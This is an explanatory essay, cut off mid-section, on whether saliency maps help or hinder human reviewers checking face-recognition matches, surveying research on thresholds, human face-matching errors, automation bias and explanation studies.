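# Do saliency maps help or hurt people who check AI identifications?

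## How a machine match reaches a human reviewer

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces and scores how alike they are. Police forces use it to identify people caught on camera, and passport offices use it to catch applicants who already hold a passport under another name. The software makes mistakes, so before acting on its output, these organisations usually have a human reviewer look at the photographs and judge whether they show the same person.

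A saliency map, or heatmap, is one aid that developers offer reviewers. It is a colour overlay marking the parts of an image that most influenced the software's output. Developers hope that seeing what drove a match will help reviewers catch wrong ones. Few researchers have tested this directly by giving saliency maps to people checking face matches. Most of the relevant evidence comes from people who checked faces without a map, or who used one for another task, such as reading medical scans.

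### From photograph to lead

Suppose a shop camera records a theft by someone nobody recognises. An officer picks a frame that shows the face, called the probe image. In Britain the officer can search it against the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody images (police photographs of people they detain). Police forces were running about 25,000 of these searches a month in December 2025, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the system.

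The matcher is the software that compares faces. It uses a neural network to turn each face into a long list of numbers, called a template or embedding, and compares these lists rather than the photographs themselves. The network is trained to produce similar lists for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. The database images were converted when they were added, so a search only has to convert the probe and compare its list with the stored ones. The method works very well, but Kim, Jain and Liu (2025) explain in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* that the network blends scars, expression, age and every other visible cue into a single list, which makes it hard to tell which of them contributed to a match. Saliency maps are an attempt to recover some of that information.

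Each comparison produces a similarity score, but different matchers use different scales. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from the US standards institute NIST, gives the scores from two recent matchers for one pair of photographs of John Lennon. One matcher returned 6803.72 and the other 0.4118, and both counted as strong matches. A score is also not a probability, so 99 out of 100 does not mean a 99 per cent chance that both photographs show the same person. That chance also depends on the quality of the probe and on whether the right person is in the database.

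The system's owner turns scores into decisions by setting a threshold, the value above which the matcher declares a match. A false match occurs when pictures of two different people score above the threshold, and a missed match occurs when two pictures of the same person score below it. The false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that score above the threshold. The owner can lower this rate by raising the threshold, but that leads to more missed matches.

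The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the full results of the test of the British system, which measured this trade-off. The testers searched a database of about 180,000 images. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. At a threshold of 0.9 on this matcher's scale, searches for people who were absent produced no false positives, but the success rate for people who were present fell to 91.9 per cent. At 0.8, false positives occurred in 0.04 per cent of searches for absent White subjects, 4.0 per cent for Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent for Black subjects. The rate for Black women was 9.9 per cent. The probe photographs were generally good, unlike many stills from shop cameras.

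So the threshold is partly a decision about how many leads the police want. When police chiefs raised it on the national database to reduce this kind of bias, forces complained that they were getting fewer potential suspects, as Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* revealed. The share of searches that returned potential matches had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent, according to DESIblitz, which cites the Guardian. In response, the chiefs reversed the change the following month.

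The same threshold also has different consequences in different tasks. At a passport gate, the matcher compares the traveller with a single stored photograph (one-to-one verification). The police search compares the probe with everyone in the database (one-to-many), and each comparison is another chance of a false match. The expected number of false matches is roughly the size of the database times the false match rate. At a rate of one in a million, an impostor at the gate has a one-in-a-million chance of getting through, while a search of 19 million images would return about 19 false matches.

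A one-to-many search returns a list of candidates, with the most similar faces at the top. Grother describes two ways to configure it. The owner can ask for every face that scores above a threshold, which may be none, or for a fixed number of faces whatever their scores. With a fixed number, the matcher returns a full list even when the person in the probe is not in the database. Grother puts the software's false alarm rate in that case at 100 per cent. The reviewer alone must then determine that none of the candidates is a match.

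In the British system, a trained operator goes through the list. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer looks at it again alongside the other evidence. The Home Office treats the result as intelligence, which officers must corroborate before acting on it. American practice is looser. Garvie (2023), writing for defence lawyers, reports that most US agencies call a match an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest, but that most jurisdictions require no training for the officers who pick the match from the list. Some officers also edit the probe before they search, for instance by pasting another person's open eyes over the subject's closed ones, and the matcher cannot detect the change.

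### What a saliency map adds to the screen

Picture the probe and one candidate side by side, each under a translucent wash of colour. Conventions vary, but red often marks regions that raised the similarity score and blue marks regions that lowered it. On one pair the red might lie across the brows and the bridge of the nose in both photographs, with a patch of blue on the chin, where one man has a beard. (One way to compute such a map is to hide a small patch of the face, score the pair again and record how far the number moves.)

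The saliency map shows a reviewer which parts of the two images raised or lowered the score, but not whether the two people are the same. Two brothers may have the same brows, for example, and the map would then be right to mark the brows as raising the score even though the match is false. Any pair that clears the threshold has something in the images that raised its score, so the map will have areas to colour red whether the match is true or false.

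To judge a match from the map, the reviewer has to know which regions should count. Red on the brim of a hat or on pasted-in eyes is a good reason to doubt the match. Red on the nose would be expected whether the match is right or the candidate is a stranger with a similar nose.

### Why strangers are hard to match

This matters because reviewers make many mistakes on their own. Under optimised laboratory conditions, people comparing two good photographs of strangers, taken on the same day, typically get 10 to 20 per cent of pairs wrong, according to *Face matching in a long task*. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) cites the same range and adds that it holds even for people who match faces for a living. Poor images, time pressure and older photographs increase the error rate.

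This surprises people because they easily recognise friends in bad photographs, but they have seen a friend's face in many kinds of light and many moods. Bindemann and Hole (2020), in *Understanding face identification through within-person variability in appearance*, describe an experiment in which participants sorted 40 everyday photographs of just two people into one pile for each person. The 20 participants who did not know the faces made a median of 7.5 piles, and none of them sorted the photographs correctly. Participants who knew the two faces were almost perfect. Someone looking at a stranger cannot easily tell whether two pictures differ because of the person or the lighting, and learning how one face varies helps little with the next.

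Experience on the job does not seem to fix this. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers compared photographs with live people and accepted 14 per cent of the "fraudulent" photographs. They did no better than students. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to how long they had served.

Candidate lists are even harder, because the matcher selects the strangers who look most like the probe. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, built lists of eight faces from a database of more than a million passport photographs. The adult targets' two pictures were taken almost ten years apart on average. Students answered only 45 per cent of the adult lists correctly. Passport staff who reviewed such lists at work did no better than the students. Examiners,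 who were trained forensic specialists, scored 20 percentage points higher, but this is a rough estimate because there were only seven of them. An earlier experiment with ten-face line-ups and photographs taken minutes apart found errors of about 30 per cent.

These studies measure how well people match faces in general, but a reviewer's most important job is to catch the pairs that a matcher has got wrong. For *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained people false matches from four commercial matchers, mixed with some true matches. The reviewers saw neither a score nor a verdict. They accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches at the loosest threshold setting and 21 per cent at the strictest. A stricter threshold leaves fewer errors, but those that remain are the closest lookalikes, which are hard for people too. The reviewers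 also accepted only about two-thirds of the true matches (counting "not sure" as a rejection). All the images were of high quality, so reviewers would have even less reason to trust their own judgement of faces in camera footage.

### Leaning on the machine too much or too little

Real reviewers usually see the machine's output, and it affects them. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes a study in which researchers shuffled the ranked lists from a fingerprint search system before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and declared it a match more often, whether or not it was one.

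*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of automation bias from a strong one. In the weak form, a person never consults the contrary evidence, like a reviewer who confirms a match without looking at the ears. In the strong form, the reviewer sees that the ears differ and confirms the match anyway. A display that directs attention could plausibly help with the weak form, but it is less clear how it could help with the strong one.

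Overreliance means accepting machine advice that is wrong, as when a matcher pairs two strangers and a reviewer who would have rejected the pair unaided confirms it because the screen shows a match. Underreliance means rejecting advice that is right, as when a reviewer overrules a correct match between a man and his ten-year-old mugshot because he has since gone grey and put on weight. The same group of people can make both mistakes. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants failed to correct a simulated system's rare errors and also overturned some of its correct decisions. With the system's help, the average participant was less accurate than the system alone. An aid for reviewers therefore has to help them reject wrong matches without making them reject correct ones.

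### Trust is not accuracy

Studies of such aids measure different things, and people often quote a result on one as if it were a result on another. Accuracy is the share of judgements that are correct. Agreement is how often the reviewer's answer matches the machine's. Confidence is how sure reviewers are of their own answers, and stated trust is how much they say they trust the system when a researcher asks.

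A reviewer can agree with a machine more often, and even become more accurate, while catching fewer of its errors. Suppose a matcher is right on 93 pairs out of 100, about as good as the one that Kokje and colleagues used, and a reviewer working alone is right on 85 per cent of pairs, easy and hard alike. The reviewer would catch about six of the matcher's seven errors. If a persuasive display then led the reviewer to accept every verdict, agreement would rise to 100 per cent and accuracy would rise from 85 to 93 per cent. Trust and confidence would presumably rise too. But the reviewer, who is there to catch the matcher's errors, would now catch none of the seven. The most useful studies for this question therefore report accuracy separately for the cases where the machine was wrong.

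A reviewer who trusts the machine more accepts more of its suggestions, right or wrong, whereas better oversight requires telling the right ones from the wrong ones. Some evidence suggests that displays can increase trust without improving oversight. When Kokje and colleagues added a similarity rating to the machine's plain verdict, participants became more certain and very slightly more accurate overall, but no better at dismissing wrong advice. This result applies only loosely to saliency maps, which are a different kind of display. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review that covers explanations of AI output more broadly, Conti (2026) similarly concludes that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to make decisions more accurate.

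That leaves three answers to whether a saliency map improves the check. The first is that it helps, because a reviewer who sees that a match rests on a hat brim or a patch of glare can reject it. The second is that it misleads, because highlighting plausible-looking features makes a wrong match more convincing. The third is that the map matters less than how the review is organised, above all whether the reviewer judges the faces before or after seeing the machine's answer.

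## The argument that saliency maps help reviewers catch false matches

Forensic examiners have to justify their conclusions about faces. They follow written standards to compare the shape of each feature, measure facial landmarks and look for matching scars and blemishes. But the candidates they examine often come from a matcher that gives a score without reasons. In *Explainable Face Recognition*, Williford, May and Byrne (2020) developed saliency maps to find out which features the matcher had used, and whether these were the features in the examiners' standards. They expected a successful system to give examiners more confidence in the matcher.

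More confidence alone would not help anyone catch an error, but other developers have asked for more than that. Phillips and Przybocki (2020), in *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics*, argue that when a system is wrong, its explanation should show how it went wrong. Knoche and Rigoll (2023), in *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification*, describe how a reviewer might use such an explanation. Their software gives each verdict a confidence score, which estimates the chance that the verdict is correct, and a map that colours similar regions green and dissimilar ones red. For future work, they propose using the score to pick out difficult pairs and sending those to a person, with the map as support. They did not test this on reviewers.

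Developers still describe a similar goal. In *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026) want systems to give users evidence to "understand, assess, and challenge" a decision. They add that existing explanations, including saliency maps, mainly show where a model finds its evidence, which leaves open whether that evidence justifies the match.

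### How a map could expose a false match

The argument's premise is that people and matchers use partly different features to compare faces. A map shows the reviewer which features the matcher used, so the reviewer can examine those closely and also check the parts of the image that the matcher ignored. A difference in either could reveal that the match is false.

*Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching* (Wazzan, Wright and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example. It involves TraffickCam, a search engine that helps analysts combat human trafficking by identifying the hotel in a photograph. The analyst submits a picture, and the system returns the most similar rooms in its database. In one pair of pictures from different hotels, the saliency map highlights the bed scarves, the decorative strips of cloth laid across the beds. The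 scarves look alike at a glance, but their stripes differ when examined closely. The lamps, which lie outside the highlighted region, also differ in shape and style, so the analyst has two reasons to reject the match.

A map could help with true matches in the same way. In a pair from the same hotel, the map highlights the headboard and lamps. The artwork on the walls, which the system did not rely on, is also similar, so it gives the analyst extra evidence that the match is right.

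Wazzan and colleagues chose these pairs to show how a map could work. In their experiment, people with maps were no more accurate than people without them. The same reasoning could still apply to faces. If the map marks the brows, a reviewer can compare the brows and then look for a mole on the cheek. Edakoth and colleagues point out that people can use marks, scars and tattoos that a matcher may ignore.

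### Do people and matchers disagree about faces?

The argument depends on people and matchers judging faces differently. If they judged faces the same way, the same lookalikes would fool both, and a map would only direct reviewers to features they already found convincing. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) provides the main evidence that they differ. It compared the responses of 177 people, from novices to examiners, with those of 10 open-source face recognition networks on a forensic proficiency test of 20 difficult pairs of faces.

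They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings of the pairs by similarity are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation between people and networks was 0.27 for pairs showing the same person. For pairs showing different people it was −0.19, so the networks tended to give higher similarity scores to the strangers whom people found less alike. This lends the argument some support, because a reviewer should then find many of a matcher's false matches easy to reject.

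However, only seven of the pairs showed different people, and the correlation was weak. Towler and colleagues also measured how similar the faces seemed overall, which does not show which features anyone used. The results from Edakoth and colleagues suggest the opposite, because people had the most trouble with the false matches that scored highest. These results are probably a better guide to what a reviewer faces, since a commercial matcher had wrongly matched every one of those pairs. People and matchers may well use different features, but both seem to rate many of the same strangers as similar.

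Towler and colleagues also found that averaging the responses of human experts with those of networks was almost always more accurate than averaging the responses of either group alone. This supports the idea that each has something to add. But the gain came from combining independent judgements and did not require anyone to see an explanation.

A little evidence suggests that people can learn from the features a network uses. Zee, Gali and Nwogu (2019), in *Enhancing Human Face Recognition with an Interpretable Neural Network*, trained networks to distinguish two similar-looking Bollywood actresses, Aishwarya Rai and Priyanka Chopra. Heatmaps and related tests suggested that the forehead and cheekbones were the most useful regions. The researchers then showed pairs of photographs for 1.2 seconds each to people who did not know the actresses, and asked whether both pictures showed the same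 woman. Fifteen people given no advice got 52.67 per cent right, barely better than guessing. Another 15, told to look at the forehead and cheekbones, got 63.67 per cent.

Of the experiments on faces, this one comes closest to testing the argument, but it is small and Zee and colleagues report no significance test. The participants heard a verbal hint instead of seeing a map, and they were not checking a machine's answer. The hint also described where two particular women differ, which the networks had learned from thousands of photographs of them. By contrast, a saliency map on a false match mostly marks where two strangers look alike.

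### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an AI's explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it helps them verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze to check. If the AI draws its route, they can follow the line and see whether it goes through a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, for which finding a solution may take an enormous search but checking a proposed one is quick.

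On this view, faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, matters less than developers tend to assume. A route through a maze proves that the maze has an exit, even if the model didn't use that route to find its answer. But a saliency map could show exactly how a matcher reached its score and still leave the reviewer unsure whether the two photographs show the same person.

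Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judge that the explanation allowed verification in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Among the other 24, they found only three such gains, and in those three people did as well with just the AI's answer and its confidence. Two of the 24 involved saliency maps for image classification, and neither showed a gain. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

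Fok and Weld accept that an explanation that highlights important features can reveal a fatal flaw, as when a system that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan highlights something outside the lung. In a face match, the map might highlight a hat brim. They give two reasons why this seldom improves decisions. A system can be wrong for a believable reason, such as two strangers having similar noses. It can also be right for a bad reason, as when a matcher gives a high score to two photographs of the same man partly because he wears the same hat in both. A reviewer who rejects that match because of the hat makes a new mistake, and one who disregards the score still has to compare the faces without help.

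Some visual explanations may work better than ordinary saliency maps. A correspondence explanation shows which points in two images the model treated as the same, which gives the user specific details to compare. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) tested these displays on people checking an AI's labels for birds and for general images. The displays helped users reject wrong labels more accurately than any other method in the study, and users and AI together were more accurate than either alone. This is probably the best experimental support for the idea that saliency maps help reviewers catch false matches, although the study used a different task and kind of display.

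Recent work on language models takes up the same idea. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes measuring whether a justification helps people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes a test of several aids for checking AI answers drawn from documents. People relied more on the AI when they had an explanation written by a language model than when they had only the document, and they missed errors as a result. Both papers concern text, but they support the point that an explanation can persuade people without making an answer easier to check.

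### The maze experiments

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) used mazes to test a related idea, that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right. On this view, many people will accept the answer without checking if reading the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance when the task is hard and they make checking much easier.

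Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people managed alone in pilot tests. The mazes were grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. In the first study, 170 people saw only the AI's suggestion, and another 170 also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

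The highlights made no clear difference to overreliance in the small and medium mazes. In the large mazes, they made people more accurate and reduced overreliance by an estimated 1.74 in the units of the researchers' statistical model (95 per cent credible interval 0.89 to 2.76).

The researchers then recruited 170 more people and gave them the route in words ("left, up, right" and so on), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. These people accepted more wrong suggestions in the medium and large mazes than people who saw highlights, and did no better than people who had no explanation. The words described the same route as the highlights, so the difference came from how easily people could check it.

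An exploratory study made the errors even more obvious by turning the rest of a wrong route blue once it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in this group accepted a wrong suggestion. With so few people, the true acceptance rate may not be zero, but the result suggests that people will reject an answer when they can plainly see that it is wrong. In another study, with 114 people, participants overrelied on the AI less when the bonus for each correct maze was 50 cents instead of one cent, so a reviewer's willingness to check may also depend on the stakes.

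### From mazes to faces

Face matching meets half of the condition for an explanation to help, because it is hard, like the large mazes, and leaves plenty of room for an aid to make checking easier. But a saliency map offers nothing as easy to check as a line through a wall. If it marks the brows of two strangers, the reviewer still has to decide whether the brows belong to the same person, which is the original problem confined to a smaller part of the face. Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to highlighted patches of an image, which give only incomplete information about how a model reached its answer.

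The bed scarves are easier to check than brows because a printed stripe stays the same from one photograph to the next. Brows change with expression and lighting, so a visible difference proves little. Williford and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between lookalikes are subtle and rarely confined to one feature. Knoche and Rigoll note that their maps cannot show similarities that extend across the whole face, such as its shape or skin colour. In one of their examples, the map marks the noses of two different people as very similar, and a reviewer who followed the map and examined the noses might well find them similar too.

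Another of Fok and Weld's mazes is more like the reviewer's problem. It has three exits, and the AI has to pick the nearest. Drawing the route to one exit hardly helps, because the person still has to work out how far away the others are. Similarly, a reviewer who sees that two noses are alike still doesn't know how many other people have a nose like that.

Williford and colleagues found that saliency maps for a single pair of faces nearly always highlight the nose and the area around the eyes. To make the maps more informative, they added a third face, so that the maps mark the parts of the probe that resemble one candidate more than another. This could help a reviewer choose between two people on a candidate list. But if the right person is not on the list, the map only shows why one stranger scored higher than another.

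A map might still help by making reviewers slow down and compare features one at a time. Edakoth and colleagues cite earlier research in which telling untrained people to focus on specific facial features made them more accurate. But a supervisor could give that instruction without a map. A map also sends reviewers first to the features that made the pair look alike, when the signs of a false match are more likely to be somewhere else.

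The argument is most convincing for matches with an obvious flaw, such as a high score that depends on glare or a hat. Knoche and Rigoll made an artificial example by copying the eyes from one person's photograph into another's. Their map marked the copied eyes as similar and the rest of the face as dissimilar, a pattern that a reviewer could learn to distrust. When police paste eyes into a probe, the eyes usually come from a third person, so they would stand out on the map only if they happened to resemble the candidate's. Such flaws are probably more common in searches with poor camera images than in those with good photographs.

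## The argument that saliency maps make wrong answers more convincing

When the photographs are good, a false match usually pairs two strangers who look alike, with no hat brim or pasted-in eyes to reveal the error. The saliency map marks the places where they look most alike, so a reviewer who sees it may accept the match more readily than one who sees only the photographs. The experiments behind this concern used other tasks, such as judging beer reviews and choosing meals, so they are only indirect evidence about faces.

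### Why a false match can look well explained

Suppose a face recognition system returns the wrong person, whose brows and nose resemble those of the man in the probe photo. The saliency map highlights those features, so the reviewer compares them first and sees that they are alike. This feels like new evidence for the match, but those same features produced the high score, so the reviewer has counted one resemblance twice.

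The map also doesn't show what the matcher found in the regions it marks. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a dog photograph in which the map of evidence for a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map of evidence for a flute. Saliency maps tend to highlight edges, which stay in the same place whatever the label. Rudin points out that the maps could therefore be identical for every label even if the model were always wrong. Researchers often demonstrate their methods with only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem.

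If a saliency map shows red on the nose of a face, it could mean that the matcher responded to the width of the nose or to a shadow beside it. The reviewer has to guess the reason, and will probably guess a sensible one because the nose is a sensible place to look. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), a study of people checking image labels, found that participants considered 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong answers convincing.

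### How people interpret a map

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people start by assuming an AI will decide as they would. When they see a saliency map, they compare it with the maps they would have drawn to justify each possible answer. They lean towards the answer whose imagined map is closest to the real one.

The theory uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence. When the AI must choose between two labels, A and B, it can be written as

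$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{map})}{P(B \mid \text{map})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times e^{\lambda (s_A - s_B)}$$

Here P(A) and P(B) are how likely the person thought each label was before seeing the map. The similarity s_A measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the map resembles the one the person would draw for A, and s_B does the same for B. The number λ sets how strongly people react to the difference between s_A and s_B. If λ were 2 and the map scored 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B, the odds of A over B would rise by a factor of about 2.7. If the two scores were equal, the odds would stay the same.

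Yang and colleagues tested the theory by showing people 89 pictures of objects and asking which of two labels an AI had given each one. The AI had mislabelled 59 of them. The 41 people who saw no map chose the true label in 73 per cent of trials, which suggests that they expected the AI to choose the same label they would. Another 46 people saw maps, and separate groups drew the regions they thought mattered for each label. The theory's predictions closely matched the guesses of the people who saw maps, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across the pictures.

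If the theory also holds for face matching, a saliency map could give a reviewer little reason to doubt a false match between lookalikes. Someone asked to justify the answer "same person" would presumably circle the eyes, nose and mouth, so a map that highlights those features would resemble the reviewer's own reasoning. This prediction goes beyond what Yang and colleagues tested, because their participants guessed what the AI had decided, whereas a reviewer knows the AI's answer and has to judge whether it is right.

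Yang and colleagues also found that saliency maps helped people notice the AI's errors overall. When the AI was wrong, people guessed its label about 33 per cent of the time without a map and about 47 per cent with one. When the AI was right, maps lowered the figure slightly, from about 86 to 83 per cent. Maps made guesses worse for 33 of the 89 pictures. The researchers had expected this pattern, because an AI that mislabels an object has often relied on a part of the picture that a person would not. A face matcher makes the same sort of error when it relies on a hat brim, but not when it is misled by a close resemblance.

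The theory also implies that a strange-looking map could make a reviewer reject a true match. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*. Participants underestimated an image-labelling system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of how accurate it was.

### Explanations that increase agreement with right and wrong advice

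*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known evidence that explanations persuade people whether the AI is right or wrong. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. Two were to judge whether reviews were positive or negative, one with beer reviews and the other with book reviews, and the third was to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

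Some participants worked alone, and others saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Further groups, of about 100 people each, also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, which is the text equivalent of a saliency map. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw highlights for that answer reached 88 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Although overall accuracy barely changed, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The same happened with the logic questions.

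Participants' comments suggest one reason. Among those who mentioned using the highlights, 27 per cent in the beer task and 32 per cent in the book task said they used them to read faster, while only 17 per cent said they used them to check the AI's reasoning. One book review began with praise but ended with criticism, and Bansal and colleagues note that a reader could easily stop after the opening if only that part was highlighted. A reviewer who checks only the red parts of a face would make the same mistake.

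Across all the book reviews, however, highlights improved people's accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy to spot, so participants learned to rely on it less. Participants also learned the correct answer after every review. Someone checking face matches probably has neither advantage, because the matcher's errors are mostly hard-to-spot lookalikes and the checker may never find out who the person in the probe image was.

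Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers. This made people less likely to agree with the AI when its confidence was low, but did not make them significantly more accurate overall. The nearest equivalent for faces is a map that marks dissimilar regions as clearly as similar ones. Such a map might make a reviewer more suspicious without making the differences easier to interpret.

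### When persuasion is harmless

A defender of saliency maps could reply that a persuasive display does no harm when the machine is right, and may even help. Untrained reviewers often fail to accept true matches, and a persuasive display might prevent some of those mistakes.

How much this matters depends on how many of the pairs are true matches. Suppose a map makes reviewers 5 percentage points more likely to accept any pair, true or false. If they check 1,000 pairs from a passport gate and 990 are true, they would accept, on average, about 50 more true matches and 0.5 more false ones. If they instead check 50 candidate lists of 20 faces, each containing the right person once, that is also 1,000 pairs, but they would accept an average of 2.5 more true matches and 47.5 more false ones. The reply is therefore much stronger for a gate than for a police search, where a wrong acceptance can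 also lead to an arrest.

Some explanations reduce overreliance, as the highlighted routes did in the large mazes. But a face map is probably more like the beer highlights, because neither makes an error visible the way those routes did.

### Explanations that contain no information

The mere presence of an explanation may also reassure people. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, by Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), takes its idea from an earlier experiment in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people queuing for a library photocopier. When the request was small, 60 per cent agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94 per cent if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93 per cent if the reason was "because I have to make copies". Anyone at a photocopier has to make copies, so the last reason is a placebic explanation, one that has the form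 of a reason but gives no information.

Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a mock nutrition app and asked them to plan meals for their mother. The app recommended salad for lunch, although the instructions said that she liked salad least. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw placebic ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Nobody in the first group chose the salad, but four people in each of the other two groups did. Those two groups also reported trusting the app more than the first group did.

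Ten people per group is too few to establish an effect, and a larger study found nearly the opposite. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then showed them the predictions of a simulated AI that was right half the time. Half the participants also saw explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Fewer of these people followed the AI, even though they reported trusting it more. (Only 31 participants completed the full trust questionnaire.) The bogus explanations made specific claims about the songs, which gave people something to disagree with, and everyone had already committed to their own answer.

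Together these studies make it plausible that an uninformative explanation raises stated trust, but leave it unclear whether people then follow more bad advice. Eiband and colleagues recommend placebic explanations as a comparison in future experiments. For face matching, researchers could show some reviewers the real map, others a map from a different pair of faces, and others no map. If the two groups with maps accepted false matches equally often, and more often than the group without, reviewers would be persuaded by having a map rather than by what it showed.

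### Explaining a black box or replacing it

The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that explainable AI offers doctors a false hope. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises their argument as being that explanations can help people study how a system behaves in general, but not decide whether to believe it about one patient. Users often cannot tell whether the explanation of a single case makes sense, so they fall back on an intuition that may be wrong.

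Cinà and colleagues defend explainable AI but largely concede this point for images. If a map highlights a kidney on a scan, the doctor cannot know whether the AI recognised the kidney or responded to something else in the same place. A patient's glucose level, by contrast, has a clear meaning, so a doctor can judge whether it should have affected the prediction. Saliency maps for face matches have the same problem as those for scans.

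They also argue that people's biases are a reason to train users, not to abandon explanations. Researchers often misuse p-values, but that is not a good reason to give up significance tests. Training could teach reviewers that red on the nose is not evidence of a true match. Reviewers would then have to ignore most maps and watch for the occasional strange one, which may be hard to keep up over hundreds of ordinary cases.

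Ghassemi would instead use explanations to audit systems, and would tell doctors when a model is likely to be wrong, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk Ghassemi gave in 2020. The developers of a matcher could examine the maps for thousands of known false matches and discover, say, that it relies too much on the frames of glasses. They could then fix the fault or warn reviewers about it in plain words, so that nobody would have to judge individual maps during a case.

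Rudin wants people to make high-stakes decisions with interpretable models, which they can follow directly, instead of black boxes, which are too complicated or secret to understand. Rudin argues that an explanation added afterwards can never be completely faithful to a black box, because if it captured everything the model computed, nobody would need the original model. One interpretable network identifies a bird by comparing its head, throat and feathers with typical examples from the training pictures, then adding up the similarities. It displays the same comparisons it used to identify the bird. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they came from, and suggests a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

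A matcher built this way would solve the problem of the husky and the flute, because the reviewer would know which parts it had compared and how similar it had scored them. It would need a different design from the bird network, because that network learns examples for a fixed set of species, while a matcher has to compare people who were not in its training data. It could still lead a reviewer to accept a false match, because an accurate display of a resemblance between strangers is no less convincing than a misleading one.

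One large set of experiments suggests that seeing how a model works can make its errors harder to catch. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with help from a simple model. Everyone saw the same predicted prices, but only some people saw how much weight the model gave to each feature, such as floor area. In the first experiment, the last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who saw the weights corrected these errors less than people who did not.

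The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd layouts. In a later experiment, they gave some participants a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the difference essentially disappeared. Calculating prices from a list of features is very different from identifying faces, but the result fits Ghassemi's advice to tell users when a model is likely to be wrong. For a reviewer, that might be a note that the probe is blurred or that the candidate's photograph is ten years old.

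## The argument that the order of review matters more than the display

A third view, from forensic science, is that the order of review matters more than what is on the screen, including any note that the probe is blurred. A review protects against error if the reviewer judges the evidence before seeing the machine's answer. Otherwise the answer can act as an anchor, pulling later judgements towards it. A reviewer who has already seen a proposed match may look for resemblances, and a blurred image usually contains some.

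Much of the evidence comes from fingerprints, because examiners have long worked from computer-generated candidate lists. In the best-documented failure, the FBI wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, as the source of a print from a terrorist attack in Spain.

### How the FBI matched the wrong man

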